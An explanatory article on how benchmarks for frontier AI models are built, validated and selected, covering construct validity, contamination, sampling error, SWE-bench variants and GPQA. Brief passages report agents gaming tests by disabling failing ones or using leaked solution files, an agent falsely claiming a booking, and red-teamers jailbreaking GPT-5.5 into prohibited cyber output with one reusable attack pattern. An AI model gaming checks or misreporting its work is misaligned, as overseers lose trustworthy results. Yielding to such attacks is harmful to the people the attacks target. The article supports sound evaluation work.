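# How benchmarks for frontier AI models are sourced, validated and combined

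## What is a capability benchmark, and what makes one valid?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to estimate what an AI model can do. The tasks may be multiple-choice science questions, school mathematics problems or bugs to fix in real software. If two laboratories run the same tasks and grade them the same way, they can compare their models, and repeating the test each year gives a rough record of progress. The benchmarks that get the most attention today test large language models (LLMs), especially frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

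Benchmarking predates language models. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace it to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military agency that had for years funded machine vision and translation projects that made grand promises. In the late 1980s, DARPA adopted what later became known as the Common Task Framework. Researchers received public data for one narrow problem, and their systems were then tested on unseen data. The framework drew attention away from sweeping claims about artificial general intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers are making such claims again, now based on benchmark scores.

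### From one question to a score

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 questions to test whether a model can do arithmetic with clock times. Each question is called an item. One item reads: "A train leaves at 14:35 and the journey takes 2 hours 50 minutes. When does it arrive?" The evaluator grades responses against an answer key, which gives 17:25 for this item.

The evaluator wraps the item in a prompt, which may add instructions or a few worked examples. Software known as a harness (or scaffold) sends the prompt to the model. In more elaborate tests, the harness also supplies tools such as a calculator or a web browser, stores the results of earlier steps and allows retries after an error. The model replies, "It arrives at 5:25 pm." A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the response counts as correct. A program that looks for the exact characters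 "17:25" rejects this reply, although the time is right. A program that first converts all times to one format accepts it. Finally, a metric turns the 100 verdicts into a number. Here it is accuracy, the share of correct responses, and the model gets 80%.

Agents are models that work through many steps with tools, and testing them requires some additional terms. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial, the full record of the attempt a transcript, and the final state of the environment the outcome. A grader that reads only the agent's closing message can be wrong, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Anthropic also notes that a test of an agent always tests the model and its harness together.

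*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon, which in a capability benchmark is the capability itself. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the task is to give a short answer, the metric is exact match with the answer key, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Evaluators usually call the phenomenon the construct.

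Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels in measuring a capability: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instrument and the individual measurements. For the clock benchmark, the background concept might be "understanding time", and a systematized version would be "adding and subtracting durations of under a day, including across midnight". The instrument is the 100 questions with their grader, and the verdict on the train question is one measurement. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Researchers who do this have no written definition to check the questions against.

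### Other kinds of test

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews 52 studies of recommended practice, found that people use the word "evaluation" for everything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of risk across society. An automated benchmark, in which software runs the items and grades the responses, is at the narrow end of that range.

Examples from computer security show how a capability benchmark differs from related evaluations. A benchmark might test whether a model can find a flaw in a program. A human-uplift study would test whether students with the model find more flaws than students with only a search engine. In a red-team exercise, testers would try to persuade the model to drop its refusal to help with an attack. A propensity test would look at what the model tends to do, such as whether it breaks into a system it comes across when nobody has asked it to.

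A model may be very good at finding flaws on its own but give a beginner little help, if the beginner cannot tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the same distinction between tests of a model's outputs and tests of how people perform with or without access to it.

### Who uses the scores

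Developers use benchmarks to decide whether a model is ready for release. Some suites check that a new version can still do everything the old one could, and others test for new abilities, including dangerous ones that would require stronger safeguards. Developers also use outside testers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes independent tests of frontier models as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safeguards.

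Governments also run tests. Public bodies from nine countries and the European Union cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, covers automated evaluations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen before, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Benchmark scores can also have legal consequences. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of models in the higher-risk class have many more duties.

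Buyers are another audience for benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, NIST asked for comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers as well as the engineers who run the tests. NIST also acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and recommended them mainly where time, expertise or money is short. Forecasters fit trend lines to scores over time. One series they follow comes from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate.

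### The basic terms

The clock benchmark can illustrate the vocabulary that evaluators use when they argue about scores.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capability that a benchmark's authors set out to measure | The authors want to measure arithmetic with clock times. |
| Construct validity | The degree to which scores reflect the construct and not something else | Validity suffers if models lose marks for writing "5:25 pm" when the time is right. |
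| External validity | The degree to which results under test conditions hold in real use | A model that handles one-line questions may fail on a traveller's rambling email. |
| Reliability | The degree to which repeated runs of the same test agree | The same model scores 80% on Monday and 69% on Tuesday, so reliability is poor. |
| Contamination | Exposure of a model in training to a benchmark's items, answers or close variants | The developer's training data included a web page with all 100 questions. |
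| Saturation | The state in which strong models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them | Five rival models all score 99% or 100%. |

Because language models can give different responses to the same prompt, evaluators distinguish between the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts (pass@k) and the chance of succeeding every time (pass^k). Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. If the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and its chance of succeeding all three times is 0.75³, or about 42%. A mathematician who can check each proof may care only about pass@k, while a company that lets an agent handle refunds needs a high pass^k.

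The most contested term is construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they disagree about what validity consists of. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favours an account in which researchers first write down how the construct should relate to other constructs (the "nomological network") and then check whether the scores correlate as predicted. In a rival account, which Samuel Messick advanced in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to a particular interpretation or use.

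Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane. They accept that theories of a construct can help, but doubt that anyone has a good enough one for language models, because it is still unclear how these models work internally and whether their "cognition" resembles human cognition. Kane's account is probably more practical for someone reading a benchmark table, because developers, regulators and buyers draw different conclusions from the same 80% score, and the score may support one of them but not the others.

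Salaudeen and colleagues show this with a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One person concludes from its score that the model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues call textbook accuracy a criterion, something an evaluator can measure directly, whereas expert reasoning is a construct, and inferring it from the score takes a much larger step. They find the textbook claim reasonable, though even that needs some further support because Olympiad problems do not require university mathematics. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by four of the same researchers, reduces the procedure to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

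### From "the model scored 80%" to "the model can do X"

Researchers often skip the procedure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) begins from the observation that they report benchmark results as if these were the same thing as general capabilities. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the missing part as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

A measurement M(F) of a set of models F yields an inference I only when combined with assumptions A. In an image borrowed from Kane, the steps of the argument are like the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can make the crossing impossible.

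A score of 80% means that the grader accepted 80 out of 100 responses. It means that the model got 80 questions right only if the questions and answer key are sound. The evaluator may have typed 17:15 into the key by mistake, or the train may cross into another time zone, leaving the question with two defensible answers. In a coding task, the instructions may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the test looks in only one folder. An agent that saves the script elsewhere then fails despite following the instructions. Faulty items are common enough that evaluators have withdrawn widely used benchmarks after audits.

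Even if the items are sound, the model may have seen them in training and can then answer correctly from memory. If the answers have leaked, a correct response no longer shows that the model worked the answer out. OpenAI uses the term "contamination" to also cover answers that an agent can look up during the test, which affect the score in the same way.

The grader can also accept a response that does not show the ability. If the program only searches the reply for "17:25", a model that lists every minute from 17:00 to 18:00 passes. Such false passes may be accidental. Evaluators call it reward hacking when a model gets its score through a shortcut that does not show the intended capability. Agents with access to a computer have many such shortcuts. The International Network mentions agents that disable failing tests or find solution files left in the test environment.

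The model's 80% score also depends on the prompt, the harness and the limits on time and computation. OpenAI gives the example of a harness that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions. With it, a model may finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler setup. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability unless the evaluator has made a serious effort at elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Conversely, a score from a well-resourced setup may overstate the performance an ordinary customer will get. Evaluators who want to compare two models have reason to hold the test conditions fixed, even if neither model then performs at its best.

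Sampling error enters because the 100 questions stand in for all the questions of the same kind that the evaluator could have asked. Freiesleben and Zezulka set this out in terms of errors. The benchmark supplies the empirical error, an average over the items in the evaluation set Dₑ:

R̂(f) = (1/|Dₑ|) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's response to item i, yᵢ is the answer in the key, and ℓ measures the discrepancy between them (0 for right and 1 for wrong, in the clock example). The goal is to estimate the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over the whole population of possible items. The empirical error is a good estimate if the items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough.

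If a model scores 80% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%. With 1,000 items, the interval would narrow to about 2.5 points either side. This calculation assumes that the items are a random draw. Nobody can test that assumption directly, as Freiesleben and Zezulka say of ImageNet, a well-known image-classification benchmark.

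Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't fix a benchmark's poor coverage. If no question involves a time span that crosses midnight, a thousand questions will only give a very precise estimate of performance on the easy part of the construct. Bean and colleagues give a real example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's results on AIME problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Psychologists call such poor coverage construct underrepresentation. They use "construct irrelevance" for the converse fault, when something outside the construct, such as an overly strict answer format, affects the score.

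A justified claim that the model can do clock arithmetic does not settle whether a railway should put the model on its help desk. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat that decision as a further inference with its own conditions. The decision rule, they say, has to reflect the real costs and benefits, treat the relevant groups fairly and avoid harmful side effects on the wider system.

A benchmark score can support a weaker claim even when it doesn't support a stronger one. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss an experiment in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set by following the original collection method. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The old scores were therefore still valid for picking the better of two models, but not as measures of accuracy on images in general.

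## How do evaluators choose which benchmarks to run?

Evaluators usually choose from the hundreds of existing benchmarks rather than write new ones, and two public documents from 2026 describe how to choose. In January, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Its first part covers setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, and the rest covers running the tests and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft.

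The two documents agree on most points, but they are not independent. NIST's AI centre hosted Network members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST later wrote that the preliminary consensus reflected much of the centre's own work, including the draft.

NIST took comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version. The Network's guide still links to the initial draft. A final version could have a different number, because NIST's November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

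### Objective and construct

An evaluator starts by writing down the reason for the test. The Network gives two examples: comparing the capabilities of several models and assessing the risk that someone will misuse a model for cyberattacks. The reason also affects the choice of metric. A company that screens job applicants with a model may care most about recall, the share of strong candidates that the model finds. If its recruiters have little time, it may prefer precision, the share of the model's picks who are strong.

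Evaluators also have to decide whether average performance is the right thing to measure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes NIST's remark that high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

The Network next asks evaluators to define the construct operationally, state what it leaves out, and measure any sub-skills separately. For example, if a model has to calculate annual growth from a sales chart and gets it wrong, it could have misread the chart or miscalculated, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

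At this stage, evaluators should decide whether a machine can grade the responses. The Network warns that automation pushes evaluators towards measuring what is easy to score. Someone who wants to know whether a model writes persuasive legal briefs may end up counting correct citations, because a program can count them. The Network recommends checking any automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

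### From a survey to a shortlist

After settling on a definition, the evaluator surveys public benchmarks. Software packages such as Inspect and Moonshot include many of them. For each candidate, the evaluator notes what it is meant to measure and how that relates to the objective. Anyone testing frontier models also rules out saturated benchmarks at this point.

The Network then advises evaluators to read the benchmark's items where possible, looking at their subject matter, intended difficulty, format and grading. This helps them judge whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome of interest. For a customer-support model, a sample of real support requests would be a direct measure. A reading-comprehension test would only be conceptually related, and the evaluator would need evidence from use cases or subject experts to justify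 the connection.

Evaluators look for benchmarks that are neither too hard nor too easy, because a test can't distinguish between models if they all fail it or all score near the maximum. A human baseline helps evaluators interpret the scores. For example, a score of 10% is close to expert performance if specialists score 12%. The baseline needs enough people and items to be reliable.

To decide how many items are enough, evaluators can use a power analysis, which estimates the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. If two models have true success rates p₁ and p₂ and each answers its own random sample of items, the number of items needed per model is roughly:

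n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. An evaluator needs about 353 items to distinguish a model that scores 60% from one that scores 70%, and about 1,470 to distinguish 60% from 65%. Evaluators who give both models the same items usually need fewer, because hard items tend to lower both scores.

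These figures assume that the items are varied. Three hundred questions from one textbook share its quirks, so a model that happens to suit the author's style will do well on all of them. The Network therefore checks diversity separately from size.

Another risk is contamination, which keeping the questions or answers private reduces. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, argued that governments need tests of their own because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Scale has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. But outsiders cannot read private items, so they have to trust whoever checked them.

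Finally, the evaluator considers labour, computing costs and compatibility with the models under test. Published results for the same benchmark also help, because the evaluator can compare a new score with them. Preferring benchmarks with published results can conflict with the previous consideration, because a benchmark with years of results has also had years to leak into training data. The Network does not rank its criteria, so the evaluator has to settle such conflicts by returning to the objective.

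The Network's guide covers only existing evaluations, so it doesn't say what to do if evaluators find nothing suitable in the survey. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate NIST draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations that want to build assessments around their own objectives.

### What commenters found missing

The Princeton researchers objected that NIST's draft concentrates on capability and covers reliability too little. They had tested 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. In their view, accuracy hides differences that matter to anyone deploying an agent. For example, two agents might each complete 70 of 100 tasks. If an agent always fails the same 30, its operator can assign those to staff, but the operator can't plan for the failures if they change every day.

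Princeton University's researchers divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs.
- Robustness is how well it copes with reworded instructions, altered data formats or technical faults.
- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how much harm its failures cause.

They want NIST to advise evaluators to choose benchmarks that can measure these properties. Such a benchmark would allow repeated runs and deliberate changes to the prompts and environment. It would also let evaluators record the agent's confidence and state which rules the agent must not break.

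In the researchers' own data on models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. They also ran every task five times, and an evaluator with a fixed budget who did the same could run only a fifth as many tasks. That may be worthwhile for a company about to let an agent issue refunds, but probably not for someone who wants a rough ranking of twenty models.

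Civil rights groups raised a different problem in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations. The letter draws on a trial in which NFHA had several language models recommend houses to prospective buyers, to check for racial steering, the practice of directing buyers to different neighbourhoods according to their race. NFHA concluded that evaluators make the most consequential decisions at the start, when they define what to measure.

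The signatories want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to test for disparate treatment, where a model gives different outputs for identical inputs from people in different protected groups. They also want tests for disparate impact, where outcomes are unequal across those groups. Evaluators would have to document whether each benchmark they choose can detect either problem. The letter recommends involving legal and compliance staff, who might notice an omission that engineers would miss.

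Much of this concerns how models treat people, whereas NIST wrote the draft mainly for tests of capability. Still, NFHA identifies a weakness in any procedure that begins with a survey of existing benchmarks, since a suitable benchmark may not exist yet. NFHA says current benchmarks were not designed to detect the kinds of discrimination that concern it, and asks NIST to support developing new ones.

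### Three kinds of claim

In its advice to third-party evaluators, OpenAI sorts the claims they test into three types: capability under strong elicitation, controlled comparison and safeguard robustness. It uses these types mainly to decide which harness suits each test, but they also affect the choice of tasks.

When evaluators claim capability under strong elicitation, they mean that a system can complete a certain type of task when they draw out its strongest credible performance. To support this claim, they need tasks that closely resemble that type and leave room for a higher score. Short multiple-choice questions are a poor choice for claims about work that takes hours and requires tools.

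A benchmark is also more useful if success is easy to verify, because even a low success rate can then matter. If an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $2, the expected cost of a success is $40. An attacker who can recognise a working exploit might pay that. OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost per success alongside the success rate, so the evaluator should prefer a benchmark that permits repeated attempts.

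A controlled comparison tests whether one system outperforms another when both have the same tasks, scoring and budget. The evaluator needs many items at a level of difficulty where the two systems are likely to differ. Close resemblance to real work matters less if the evaluator only wants a ranking on a defined set of tasks. An error in the answer key may do little harm if it lowers both systems' scores equally. Contamination is more serious, because one developer may have trained on the test when the other did not.

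Changing a benchmark's tasks makes new results no longer comparable with old ones. When METR expanded the task suite for its time-horizon estimates and moved to new evaluation software, it retested models under the new setup, a step OpenAI cites as good practice.

Safeguard robustness is the claim that a system's protections hold up against a relevant attack. A fixed list of harmful requests can only be a starting point for testing this claim, because real attackers adapt, and a model that refuses every request on the list could still give way to a new attack. OpenAI reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. The testers built a custom harness to reuse the pattern from one turn to the next.

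A refusal also counts as success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it hides what the model can do, and OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected. One benchmark score therefore can't be evidence of both weak capability and strong safeguards.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to test the claim "this model can fix bugs in a codebase it has not seen". The word "can" makes this a claim about capability under strong elicitation. A workable definition of the construct is the ability to fix a bug without breaking anything else, given the complete software project and a bug report. "Not seen" means that the project was absent from the training data, though the model may read it during the test. The definition excludes adding new features and finding unreported bugs.

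An evaluator could start a list of candidates with the benchmarks that developers use. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) ranks the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025. The 15 most popular include the coding benchmarks LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot, and the broad multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can repair a program would rule out MMLU-Pro first. Only about 3% of its questions concern computer science, and those are multiple choice, so they test knowledge about programming but not the ability to fix a program.

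LiveCodeBench keeps adding new programming-contest problems, which makes contamination easier to avoid. But the evaluator rejects it because the problems are short and self-contained. Even when a model has to repair code, it is correcting its own solution to a contest problem, so it never has to find its way around a large project. The evaluator also rejects Aider Polyglot because its tasks are small public exercises, although they do require the model to edit files in several programming languages.

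SWE-bench Verified fits the claim much better. It consists of real issues from open-source Python projects, and software tests check whether the model's changes resolve them. It would be a serious candidate if the claim were only "this model can fix bugs". However, the projects are public and well known, so a frontier model was very probably trained on their code, and perhaps on the fixes too. The evaluator rejects it as evidence about unseen code but may still run it to check the harness, because a score far below the model's published result probably means the harness is faulty.

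SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, includes tasks from companies' private codebases. The evaluator provisionally accepts these tasks, provided Scale grants access and a sample passes inspection. The tasks from public projects have the same weakness as SWE-bench Verified.

The best evidence would come from a new private set, for example 150 recent bug fixes from 15 companies' projects in several languages. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly constructed tasks, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. The evaluator would also have to delete each project's later history, which might contain the actual fix, and make sure the tests accept any valid repair. Programmers who don't know the projects could try to fix some of the bugs to provide a baseline.

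If the model then fixed 90 of the 150 bugs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 52% to 68%. In practice the interval would be somewhat wider, because bugs from the same project resemble one another. The result would support the claim that the model can fix many bugs in unfamiliar projects of this kind, but would provide little evidence about its performance on languages or types of software missing from the set.

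### What developers choose in practice

Developers' announcements show little sign of such a procedure. Baack and colleagues collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned and classified each by what its creators claim it measures. For the analysis, they counted different sizes of one model as a single release. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks. Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark.

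Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. AIME 2025, from the American mathematics competition, was highlighted most often, appearing in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5%. A reader who wants to compare two new models will therefore often find that their developers reported different tests.

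Baack and colleagues measured a benchmark's popularity by multiplying the number of developers that highlighted it by the number of releases in which they did so, then taking the square root. A benchmark that nine developers highlight across 36 releases scores 18, while one that a single developer highlights across 36 releases scores 6. This prevents a developer with many releases from dominating the ranking.

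Some of the fragmentation may reflect differences between products, since the study covers models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and these need different tests. But product differences don't explain why the same benchmark gets different labels. Only 53.7% of the announcements that featured LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding benchmark. Others listed it under reasoning or agent abilities, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". An evaluator who relied on these labels would have trouble working out what the benchmark measures.

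Developers also highlight benchmarks they created themselves. In 36 cases, a developer evaluated one of its own models on a benchmark it had created in whole or in part, and OpenAI alone had created ten such benchmarks. A developer may have a good reason to do this, such as the lack of a suitable public test. But outsiders have more reason to inspect the questions before accepting the score when the company that chose them also sells the model.

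Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now serve more as flexible narrative devices than as standardised measurement tools. Their data support this for publicity but are weaker evidence of how developers test models internally, because the study left out technical papers and model cards, where developers report test results and limitations in more detail. This omission also limits what can be concluded from their finding that none of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias or safety, since developers usually report such tests in model cards.

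Published criticism seems to have little effect on these choices. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. More than 60% of the dataset's mentions of that benchmark came after FutureHouse published its review.

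*BetterBench* (2024), by Anka Reuel and colleagues, includes a checklist that evaluators can use to check a benchmark's quality before adopting it. The team scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, covering every stage from design to maintenance, and found large differences in quality, with significant problems even in widely used benchmarks. Most of the 24 did not report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to replicate. An evaluator who follows the Network's steps with such a benchmark will have to work out the uncertainty themselves and cannot easily use the published scores to check a new setup.

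## Where do the test tasks come from?

Benchmark builders can reuse exams written for people, extract tasks from records of real work, pay experts to write new ones, hold open competitions, generate puzzles with software, or collect problems nobody has solved. The choice affects what a benchmark costs, how much it resembles real work, how easily its answers leak into training data, and what kinds of mistakes it contains.

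### Exams written for people

The easiest source is an exam that already exists. MMLU, for years a standard test of general knowledge for language models, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. According to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, university students collected the questions from free online sources. The students could infer a question's difficulty from its source. Professional psychology questions came from an exam for practising psychologists, and high-school questions came from Advanced Placement exams. Some exams also came with human results. On US medical licensing exams, for example, a test-taker at the 95th percentile scores about 87%.

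Taking tasks from existing exams has drawbacks. A web crawler can find whatever a student can find, often with the answers attached. Benchmark builders also inherit any mistakes in the answer key and may add more when they copy it. Because examiners have to mark thousands of scripts, exam questions are usually short and have one agreed answer, which is true of little professional work.

When scores on MMLU began to level off, other researchers rebuilt it as MMLU-Pro. They ran eight models on the questions and removed 5,886 that most of the models answered correctly. They added harder questions from other datasets and had GPT-4 Turbo write wrong options for them. They also raised the number of options from four to ten to make guessing less useful. People checked the results, and Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged remaining problems for a second human check.

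Using a brand-new exam avoids the problem of test questions leaking into training data. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' work, but the Olympiad has only six problems a year.

### Tasks mined from code repositories

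Programmers leave detailed records of their work on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. A user reports a bug in an "issue", and a programmer proposes a fix in a "pull request", which often includes tests to check the fix. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned such records into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each fix, and kept a pull request only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, or about 2.5% of the pull requests.

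The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds if all the tests pass.

The programmers who wrote these tests had one particular fix in mind, not the grading of other people's solutions, so the tests can reject a different but valid fix. The issue and the tests may also cover different problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three. The task description mentions only one, so a model that does exactly what the description asks will fail.

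OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. The engineers rated how clearly each issue described the problem on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant that it was underspecified. The harshest of the three ratings decided the label, according to *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's later audit still found many faulty tasks.

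*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a Scale AI benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Scale holds out another 858 tasks, from 12 other open-source projects, to check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones. The remaining 276 tasks come from 18 private codebases that Scale bought from start-ups.

For the open-source tasks, Scale chose only projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect these licences to deter companies from training on the code. They are probably a weak deterrent, because the code is still public and a developer may believe that the licence doesn't restrict training.

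Scale also changed the tasks. Engineers built a working environment for each codebase, and reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. Annotators added a list of requirements to each task and, where relevant, the names of the functions that the tests call. These additions make grading fairer but the tasks less realistic, since working out what a vague bug report means is part of a programmer's job. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark tests whether models can implement a well-described change, not whether they can resolve ambiguity.

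Scale's tasks are otherwise closer to professional work than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 problems require changing only one or two lines. Scale left out such small edits, and its reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of those from start-ups. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company codebases, although models may also have been more familiar with the public projects.

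Automated pipelines can produce far more tasks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collected 21,336 tasks with such a pipeline, and its successor, SWE-rebench V2, covers 20 programming languages. Badertdinov and colleagues report how many pull requests remained after each stage:

| Stage | Pull requests remaining |
|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
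| Comes from a suitable project | 583,809 |
| At least one test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 |
| Issue is clear enough | 33,049 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 |

A language-model agent tried once to install each of the 21,692 projects and succeeded with about a fifth of them. Model use for these attempts cost about $1,900 in total. Building the 583,809 test environments took 26,400 hours of computing. For comparison, one engineer spending ten minutes on each of the 41,349 tasks that reached the clarity check would need almost 6,900 hours.

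Badertdinov and colleagues used three language models instead of human reviewers, and kept a task only if all three rated the issue clear enough. They tested possible models and prompts against the human ratings from SWE-bench Verified. With the prompt they chose, a single model flagged only about 10% of the issues that people had rated as underspecified, although 83% of the issues it flagged were underspecified. Three models will flag more of these issues than one does, but many vague tasks probably still pass.

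Badertdinov and colleagues built the dataset mainly for training, where some noise is more tolerable than it would be in a benchmark. Within three attempts, the model GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the tasks labelled clean, but only 6% of those flagged for problems such as tests that require function names the description never mentions.

The team also released more than 120,000 tasks based on pull requests without a linked issue. A language model wrote the descriptions for these tasks, which introduces a different fault, because the model has seen the fix and can reveal it. In a check of 509 of these descriptions, 23% revealed some details of the solution.

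Mining also favours certain kinds of software, because a task is kept only if the project has tests and runs in a single container (an isolated package with everything the program needs). This excludes many business systems that depend on several services or an external database.

### Tasks commissioned from experts

Experts can write tasks from scratch, so that no answer is online when the benchmark is released. For GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, 61 people who had a PhD or were studying for one wrote questions in their own fields. A second expert answered each question and suggested improvements, the author revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Three specialists from other fields then tried to answer it with full access to the web.

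GPQA's questions are meant to be ones that experts can answer and outsiders cannot, even with a search engine. Experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards, while outsiders got 34%. The popular Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both experts and at most one outsider answered correctly.

Checking at this level takes a lot of skilled work. Wolfe reports that outsiders spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on a question. With three outsiders per question and 546 questions in the full set, that comes to about 1,000 hours, not counting the experts' time. The effort was worthwhile, according to Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI. He said on Epoch AI's podcast that GPQA took about two years to become saturated, whereas some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were saturated as soon as OpenAI released its reasoning model o1.

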